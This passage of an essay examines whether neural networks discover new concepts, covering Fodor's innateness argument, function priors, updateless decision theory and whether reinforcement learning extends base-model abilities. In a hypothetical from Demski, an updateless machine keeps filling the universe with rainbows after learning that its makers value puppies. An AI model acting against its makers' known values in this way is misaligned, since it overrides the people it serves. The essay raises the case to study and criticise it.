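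Fodor allowed that people can build some concepts from others, but he thought few of the concepts that have their own word are built this way, so nearly all the rest had to be innate. *Fodor on concepts* (2013) summarizes the principle as "no induction without a hypothesis space". *Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011) reports that Fodor later extended the argument to complex concepts too. He avoided concluding that they are all innate by attributing their acquisition to purely biological processes instead of learning. Fodor presented his puzzle at a debate between Noam Chomsky and Jean Piaget, and three decades later Niyogi, Rogers and colleagues (2005) were still asking how a child might expand her space of possible word meanings.

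Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, answers by distinguishing two spaces. The latent space contains every hypothesis a learner can represent. The explicit space contains only those it is considering, which it can compare, test and use to make predictions. Perfors compares the latent space to everything someone could type on an English typewriter with unlimited paper, which includes *The Tempest* but no poem in Russian. The explicit space is like the pages already typed.

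The latent and explicit spaces differ greatly. A typewriter with 50 keys can produce any given line of 100 characters, but someone striking keys at random would type that line with a probability of about $10^{-170}$, and nobody can read or edit the line until it has been typed. Perfors concludes that Fodor's claim is "true but trivial" if having a concept means only being able to represent it. If it means having the concept available for thought, a person can acquire a concept by moving it from the latent space into the explicit one.

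Perfors argues that any process by which a learner adds to its latent space must follow some rules, and these rules define a larger latent space that contains everything the process could produce. For example, if someone could replace the English typewriter with a Russian one, the range of possible typewriters would define the space. Only an addition that no rule could explain would fall outside this larger space. Perfors applies this argument to both brains and neural networks. It also covers self-organization. *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) proposed that richer structures can emerge this way, and illustrated the proposal with a simple neural network.

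Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, argues that Fodor wrongly assumes that anyone who does something must have the ability to do it. People sometimes do things by luck, as when a beginner hits a bullseye. A learner that samples hypotheses at random can likewise test one that it could not have formed on purpose. In Guess and Check, the random draw that fits the training data may compute a function that the network could not have produced on demand, and the fit is the reason to keep it. The function need not have been in the explicit space before the draw, although it had to be in the latent space.

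Gradient descent also has a very small explicit space. At any moment, a network's weights compute one function, and each training step either leaves that function unchanged or changes it slightly. A run of 10,000 steps on the MNIST task with 100 test images can visit at most 10,001 of the $2^{100}$ functions that fit the training set, or about one in $10^{26}$. *Unintended Consequences* cites psychological research suggesting that people working out causes and effects also keep a single hypothesis and revise it through small changes.

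The Bayesian posterior covers the whole latent space at once, but no part of an ordinary training run holds that distribution. The run moves one function after another into the explicit space. If learning a new concept means moving a hypothesis into that space, as Perfors argues, then training can discover functions even if $P_{\text{SGD}}$ and $P_B$ agree exactly. The parallel is imperfect because a person compares hypotheses, while a network runs its current function without comparing it with alternatives.

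### Does the argument prove too much?

If the deflationary argument works for networks, it seems to work for everything else that learns. If a brain has only finitely many distinguishable states, there is a fixed list of ways it could respond to the world, and no experience can take it beyond that list. Steele and Stefánsson use special relativity as a prime example of awareness growth, since nineteenth-century physicists had not even considered the theory. The deflationary argument implies that Einstein did not discover special relativity, because his brain was always able to enter the state of believing it.

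One answer is to accept this. Perfors accepts it for the latent space and adds that, if learning meant going beyond that space, either new hypotheses would appear arbitrarily or nobody could ever learn anything. But a deflationist who accepts it can no longer claim to have found a limitation of neural networks, because every possible learner shares the feature she describes and none ever makes a "discovery" in her sense.

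She might instead say that brains escape a fixed function space because they grow new connections and use notebooks and instruments. This doesn't help much either, because the biological rules that govern this growth define a larger space, and engineers can also give networks extra memory and instruments.

Her best answer is to fall back on the claim about odds. Researchers can measure how probable each common function of seven bits is before training, and use these measurements to predict how complex the learned functions will be. Nobody has a comparable distribution for Einstein's brain. This difference makes the claim about networks informative, but it reflects what researchers know about each system and does not show that only one of them can discover things. The objection therefore refutes the claim that networks discover nothing, but not the claim that whatever they learn was already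 in the space.

Perfors suggests more useful questions, such as how large the latent space is and how strongly the prior favours some parts of it. A learner that can represent only two hypotheses has far more built in than one that can represent any bell curve. Judged by the range of functions it can represent, a large network has little built in, since it can label a finite set of inputs in any way, but its prior may still strongly favour some functions over others.

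### Functions that training cannot find

A function can have positive prior probability even if training can't feasibly find it, as is probably true of parities of many input bits under standard gradient training. Even the functions that training does find can have very small prior probability, as the estimate for the language model Pythia 31M suggests. It therefore seems odd to say that an untrained network already "has" a function just because the function's prior probability is positive.

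The deflationist can reply that her argument is only about functions that training finds, and so evidently could find. This is correct, but she thereby concedes that knowing a function belongs to the fixed function space is little evidence that a network can learn it. Perfors similarly distinguishes between what an ideal learner would conclude from the data and what a learner could find by searching efficiently. The second depends on where the search begins, how it proceeds and how long it lasts.

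We could define a narrower space that contains only the functions that a given training procedure is likely to find in feasible time. This space can grow while the architecture and the prior stay the same. For example, Amani and colleagues gave hints to a language model learning chains of parities. The hints added no functions to the original space, but they made it feasible to learn a function that had been infeasible to learn without them.

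A deflationist could widen the definition again to cover every function that any teaching method could produce within a given budget, which is also a fixed set. But nobody can list all possible teaching methods or work out what they would achieve, so we usually learn that a function belongs to this set only when someone finds a way to teach it. By then, we can't use the claim that the function was there all along to predict anything.

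### Whose space is it?

Another objection is that the space of functions is part of the researcher's description of the network, and the network has no beliefs about it. The prior $P(f)$ is the probability that randomly drawn initial weights produce the function $f$. Once the initial weights and the order of the batches are fixed, training is deterministic and ends at one function. The probabilities therefore describe the many networks that random initialization could have produced, not anything inside a single network.

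Economists make a similar distinction in their models of people. In *Unintended Consequences*, an agent has rules for what to believe after observing something she had considered impossible. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø interpret these rules as the analyst's model of her behaviour, not as beliefs she consciously holds, because she need not anticipate how she will react. Piermont likewise allows the full set of states to be unobservable and treats only the smaller set of events as conceivable to the agent. If we read $P(f)$ in the same way, we cannot tell from a fixed space in the researcher's model whether the learner's own awareness has grown.

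The deflationist's best reply draws on Mahtani's account. If hidden attitudes consist in how someone would react, then an untrained network may have them too, since training it on certain data would produce a certain function. The prior also provides a measure similar to surprise. Under exact conditioning, singling out a function with prior probability $2^{-200}$ takes about 200 bits of evidence, ten times as many as for a function with prior probability $2^{-20}$.

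But the guest in the shared flat, unlike an untrained network, already understands what tenants are, and her other beliefs about the flat explain how surprised she would be. A network with random weights has no such beliefs, only a tendency to change in certain ways during training. An acorn likewise tends to become an oak without having any attitude towards oaks. Mahtani does not apply her account to childhood learning and says that it may not cover radically new concepts, and these are the cases most like training from scratch. The researcher's space is real in the sense that it supports correct predictions about training, but that is not enough to make it a set of possibilities that the network is aware of.

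### What would enlarge the space

Some changes let a network compute functions outside its original list. A network that reads seven bits and gives one of two labels can compute at most $2^{128}$ functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Adding an eighth input bit raises the limit to $2^{256}$, about $10^{77}$. Adding a third label instead raises it to $3^{128}$, about $10^{61}$. In Steele and Stefánsson's terms, the extra input bit is a refinement, because it splits each old input into two, and the extra label is an expansion.

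Adding units or layers enlarges the list of functions a network can compute only if the network could not already compute every function of its inputs. For example, a single threshold unit cannot compute XOR until more units are added. The seven-bit network that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied could already compute almost all of its $2^{128}$ functions, so more units would mainly change how probable each function is. For a large network with a finite set of inputs, enlarging the list therefore usually requires new inputs or new outputs.

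Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, built a learner that expands in both ways. It starts out unaware of some of the variables that matter for its task and some of the available actions, so it cannot observe those variables or choose those actions. An expert watches and occasionally suggests a better action than the one the learner took. If the action is new to the learner, the learner adds it to its options. Other advice can introduce new variables. The learner then rebuilds its model, keeping as much as it can of what it has learned.

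In experiments, this learner reached optimal behaviour, and keeping old information made it converge faster. The method relies on an expert who knows the whole problem and never makes mistakes, so the new possibilities come from outside the learner. A deflationist would add that the possibilities of the combined learner and expert system were fixed from the start.

An engineer who expects a new sensor could also avoid expanding the function space by starting with an eight-bit network and holding the last bit at 0 until the sensor arrives. The prior then covers all $2^{256}$ functions from the beginning, and connecting the sensor adds none. Whether the space grows therefore depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system.

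Innes and Lascarides considered a similar shortcut, which represents everything the learner is unaware of as an unlimited number of hidden states. They rejected it partly because existing versions could not handle newly discovered actions. They also objected that hidden states have no explicit meaning, which makes it hard for the learner to justify its decisions or to ask an expert about what it is missing. Spare capacity in a model can represent a new possibility once the learner encounters it, but the learner cannot use that capacity to ask about the possibility beforehand.

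## The network's prior and the beliefs of the agent it implements

The function prior $P(f)$ is a distribution over input-output rules. It belongs to the training process, because it comes from how engineers draw the initial weights. An agent's credences, or degrees of belief, are instead about states of the world, such as whether a coin is fair. If a trained network has credences at all, its weights and its activity on the current input encode them.

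Suppose a network receives a record of $n$ coin tosses with $h$ heads and outputs a probability that the next toss lands heads. It might compute $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is the answer of a Bayesian agent who initially considered every bias of the coin equally likely. Or it might compute $(h+10)/(n+20)$, the answer of an agent who was fairly sure from the start that the coin was close to fair. After three heads in three tosses, the first rule gives 0.80 and the second about 0.57. The function prior assigns each rule a probability, perhaps $10^{-30}$ and $10^{-32}$. These are the chances that random initialization produces each agent, and they don't affect what either agent believes about coins.

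A single fixed function can describe an agent whose awareness grows. For example, a network might take in a detective's case file and divide its belief equally among the suspects named so far. If the file names Ann and Bob, each gets 1/2. When the next page mentions Cara, each of the three gets 1/3. The probability that Ann or Bob did it has fallen from 1 to 2/3. Conditioning can't produce this change, because it never lowers a probability of 1. Reverse Bayesianism allows it, because the odds between Ann and Bob stay even. Yet the weights haven't changed, and neither has the function, which already had an output for every possible file.

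Another function might divide its belief between the first two suspects and ignore everyone named later. Both functions are in the support of a large network's prior, and training by exact conditioning could end at either, depending on the data. So a training process that never adds a possibility can produce an agent that does, or one that doesn't. Until the page that named Cara, the first agent could not have bet on her guilt or gone looking for her, even if one could say she was always in its latent hypothesis space.

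The example assumes that the outputs are credences, which is often wrong for a language model. Its outputs are probabilities for the next token, and a model continuing a fairy tale may give "dragon" a high probability without believing that dragons exist. To find out what a real network believes, if anything, one would have to study how it uses information when it acts, since measuring $P(f)$ wouldn't show this.

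### Choosing a policy once and for all

The difference between the two priors matters most for an agent that makes commitments, because it has to rely on the beliefs it holds at one moment. An updateless agent chooses among policies, which are rules that give an action for everything it might observe. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, then follows it whatever happens.

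The standard motivation for updateless decision theory (UDT) is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which Demski (2024) uses in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The policy of paying is worth $0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$ dollars in expectation, and refusing is worth nothing. An agent that conditions on seeing tails refuses, because paying would then only lose it $100.

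Macé and colleagues worry about agents that commit before they have thought of everything relevant. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Each driver therefore has an incentive to commit early, while they are still likely to be ignorant of something relevant.

In their version, Alice faces a predictor that foresees her policy and moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will always dare, and dares if it foresees that she will swerve in response. A "crazy" predictor always dares. If Alice's prior probability for the crazy type is $p$, her expected payoff is $-10p$ from always daring and −1 from swerving when the predictor dares, so swerving is better when $p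 > 1/10$.

Now suppose that crazy predictors have never occurred to Alice. She commits to daring and expects the predictor to swerve. It dares instead, and she realizes that it might be crazy. A closed-minded Alice ignores this and dares anyway. An open-minded Alice works out what prior she should have had at the outset, with crazy predictors included, and switches to the best policy still open to her under that prior. If she decides that she should have given each type of predictor a probability of 1/2, daring has an expected value of −5, so she swerves.

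Open-minded updatelessness changes the list of possibilities and their prior weights, but does not condition on the evidence. If Alice decides that the crazy type deserved a prior weight of only 1/20, daring is worth −0.5 and she still dares. But a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the one in front of her must be crazy, and she crashes. An agent that updated on the predictor's move would have swerved. How Alice should choose the new weights is left open.

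Open-mindedness makes Alice exploitable. A normal predictor that foresees that she will change her mind can dare on purpose, which makes her aware of the crazy type and gets her to swerve. She then receives −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have received 0. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no agent can both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They consider a compromise in which the agent revises its policy only when doing so would not make it exploitable, but they think this puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. That seems right in the example, since with $p = 1/2$ Alice loses 1 for certain to avoid an even chance of losing 10.

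### Priors that contain too much

Demski's defence starts from the opposite problem, a prior that includes too many possibilities. In one thought experiment, Omega returns every week to ask for $100 over the same coin toss, and the updateless agent keeps paying forever for the sake of a world in which the coin landed heads.

In Demski's other example, an agent's prior gives equal probability to Earth and to Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having policies that update on evidence. If the reward is worth $6,000, refusing to pay Omega on Earth is worth $3,000 in expectation and paying is worth $2,475, so the agent will refuse, however much evidence it gathers that it is on Earth. A 1% prior for Lizard World has the same effect if the reward is a hundred times larger. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior includes many worlds like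 Lizard World, and an updateless agent will keep taking them into account whatever it observes.

One remedy Demski discusses is for the agent to act updatelessly from a prior that slowly incorporates old observations, so that it eventually accepts every fact, though Demski doesn't endorse this as a strict requirement. Demski argues more broadly that decision puzzles implicitly assume the agent's prior is correct, while real agents are still working out which prior to use, so a reason that follows from an agent's prior isn't necessarily a good reason.

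One commenter on the essay replied that ordinary Bayesian agents can be led astray in the same way, for example by a high prior for a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. The commenter thought the cure was a better prior, and that finding one is a task for philosophy. Demski answered that updating agents have ways of dealing with such hypotheses that don't work for updateless ones. Another commenter suggested that for every Lizard World there may be an opposite world that cancels it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything cancels.

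The commenter cousin_it argued that an updateless agent can learn if it has the right prior. In the commenter's example, one envelope contains $100, opening another loses the agent $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. An updateless agent will do the calculation and open the right envelope, because that policy looks best in advance. Demski agreed about such cases but said the argument fails when the prior includes "nosy" hypotheses, which assign value to what happens in worlds where they are false.

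The table gives the expected utilities in Demski's example. A machine doesn't know whether its makers value puppies or rainbows. It assigns probability 1/2 to each and can easily find out which is true. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Under the nosy hypotheses, what the machine would have done in the other case counts as much as what it actually does.

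| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Find out, then make what they value | 95 | 95 |

With nosy hypotheses, the updateless machine makes rainbows even after learning that its makers wanted puppies. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) addresses this by having the hypotheses bargain. The policy must give each hypothesis at least what a machine that updates would give it, and it maximizes the product of their gains beyond that. This rules out making only rainbows. The result can be described as updateless choice from a "fair" prior that differs from the agent's "honest" one. In this example, lowering the weight on rainbows from 1/2 to 9/19 is enough to make finding out what the makers wanted as good as always making rainbows.

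A commenter there held that if both hypotheses are indifferent between worlds, rainbows are the right answer because they take fewer resources. Demski replied that this would be an avoidable catastrophe if the true values were puppies. They disagree about whether to maximize expected utility given one's uncertainty about values, or to protect whichever values turn out to be one's own. Demski also admits that the method can't choose between improvements when two hypotheses about values are exactly opposed, because the product of gains is then always zero.

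The most general objection to the 2024 essay was that nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe. An opponent could punish an agent for updating on "which beliefs I endorse" as easily as for updating on anything else, so an agent that does this gives up some of the strategic advantage of updatelessness. Demski answered that the agent can keep part of the advantage by paying Omega some of the time. This is a trade-off, as the critic said, and neither claimed to know the right balance.

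Demski also noted in 2024 that no theorem showed that updateless agents would choose to stay updateless. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of the theory.

### The function prior as a standpoint

An agent that wants a prior it will never have to revise might consider the function prior $P(f)$. This prior is exactly defined and fixed before any data arrive, so no opponent can change it by doing something unexpected. A policy is a function from observations to actions, and a large network's prior supports every function on a finite set of inputs, so no policy could later turn out to be missing from it.

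But a probability for each policy is not what Alice needs. An updateless agent ranks a policy $\sigma$ by its expected utility,

$$U(\sigma) = \sum_o p(\sigma \to o)\, u(o) ,$$

where $p(\sigma \to o)$ is the probability that following $\sigma$ leads to outcome $o$, and $u(o)$ is the value of that outcome. The function prior supplies neither factor. If 40% of randomly initialized networks would always dare, that is a fact about initialization. Alice's decision depends on whether more than 10% of predictors are crazy, and the 40% has no bearing on that.

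One could instead treat each function as a hypothesis about the world. In the MNIST task, a function that labels images is a guess about which of them show odd digits, so $P(f)$ is a prior over guesses. This prior still contains no utilities, and it covers only what the chosen inputs and outputs can express. It also has the breadth that worries Demski. An agent that stayed updateless about it would keep giving weight to labellings that the training images had ruled out. Training that approximates conditioning shifts weight away from those labellings, so the trained network is about as far from updateless towards the function prior as a learner can be.

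No agent ever held this prior, either, because an untrained network computes one function and has no beliefs about the others. Macé and colleagues want the agent to adopt the prior it should have had by its own current standards. Choosing that prior takes judgement about the world, whereas engineers choose initial weights to make training work. In Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks, changing the spread of the weights from 1 to 8 greatly changed the prior on functions. It would be strange if that change gave an agent a reason to keep or break a promise.

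The function prior is more useful to a designer, who already has beliefs and goals. If the prior favoured the detective that ignores suspects named late in a file over the one that considers them, the designer could add training files in which someone named on the last page is guilty.

### Reinforcement learning and the base model's reach

Pretrained language models raise a similar question about another distribution, the one a model already has over possible answers. After pretraining on text, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed a common version that penalizes the model for moving away from its original distribution $\pi_0$. The best possible result is

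$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta} ,$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for answer $x$, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the original model as the prior. If correct answers start with a total probability of 1/1,000, earn a reward of 1 while others earn 0, and $\beta = 0.1$, they end at about 96%. An answer that starts at exactly zero stays there.

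Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers does little more than this kind of reweighting. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version at $k = 128$. Base models also assigned high probability to their trained versions' answers, though the paper checked this on only two problems. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

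The dispute is over what a model can reach in hundreds or thousands of tries, not over literal support, since a language model gives almost any text some positive probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object to the inference from falling pass@256. A problem that a model solves in one of eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 1, so further training on it can't raise that score, but can narrow the range of answers and lower pass@256 on other problems. During training, some problems that their base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, pass@256 rose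 above the base model's on difficult tests.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most striking counterexample. The researchers wrote programming puzzles in an invented language, and a model with four billion weights solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed because there were no successes to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole family of puzzles. It remained weak on tasks that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution. The 12,800 initial failures suggest that the success rate before training was below roughly 1 in 4,000, though not necessarily zero. Even so, training made the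 model reliable at a skill that had been out of practical reach.

Reweighting can produce such a change if a solution has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds complex abilities by improving simpler ones. If a solution takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts on average. Raising the accuracy of each step to 90% raises the overall success rate to 59%. Whether this counts as a new ability or an improvement in old ones depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

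As of November 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, still describe the question as open. They found that reinforcement learning leaves models so close to their starting point that a linear approximation around the base model predicts their outputs well, which was not true of models trained to imitate example answers. When they trained a model with three billion weights only on hard problems, it became able to solve steadily more of the problems that the base model could not. After enough training, it also lost the ability to solve some easier problems, so total pass@k fell. They think this explains much of the conflict between findings, because the losses hide the gains on familiar mathematics, while on unfamiliar tasks the model has little ability to lose. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise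 attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the base model already suits the task.
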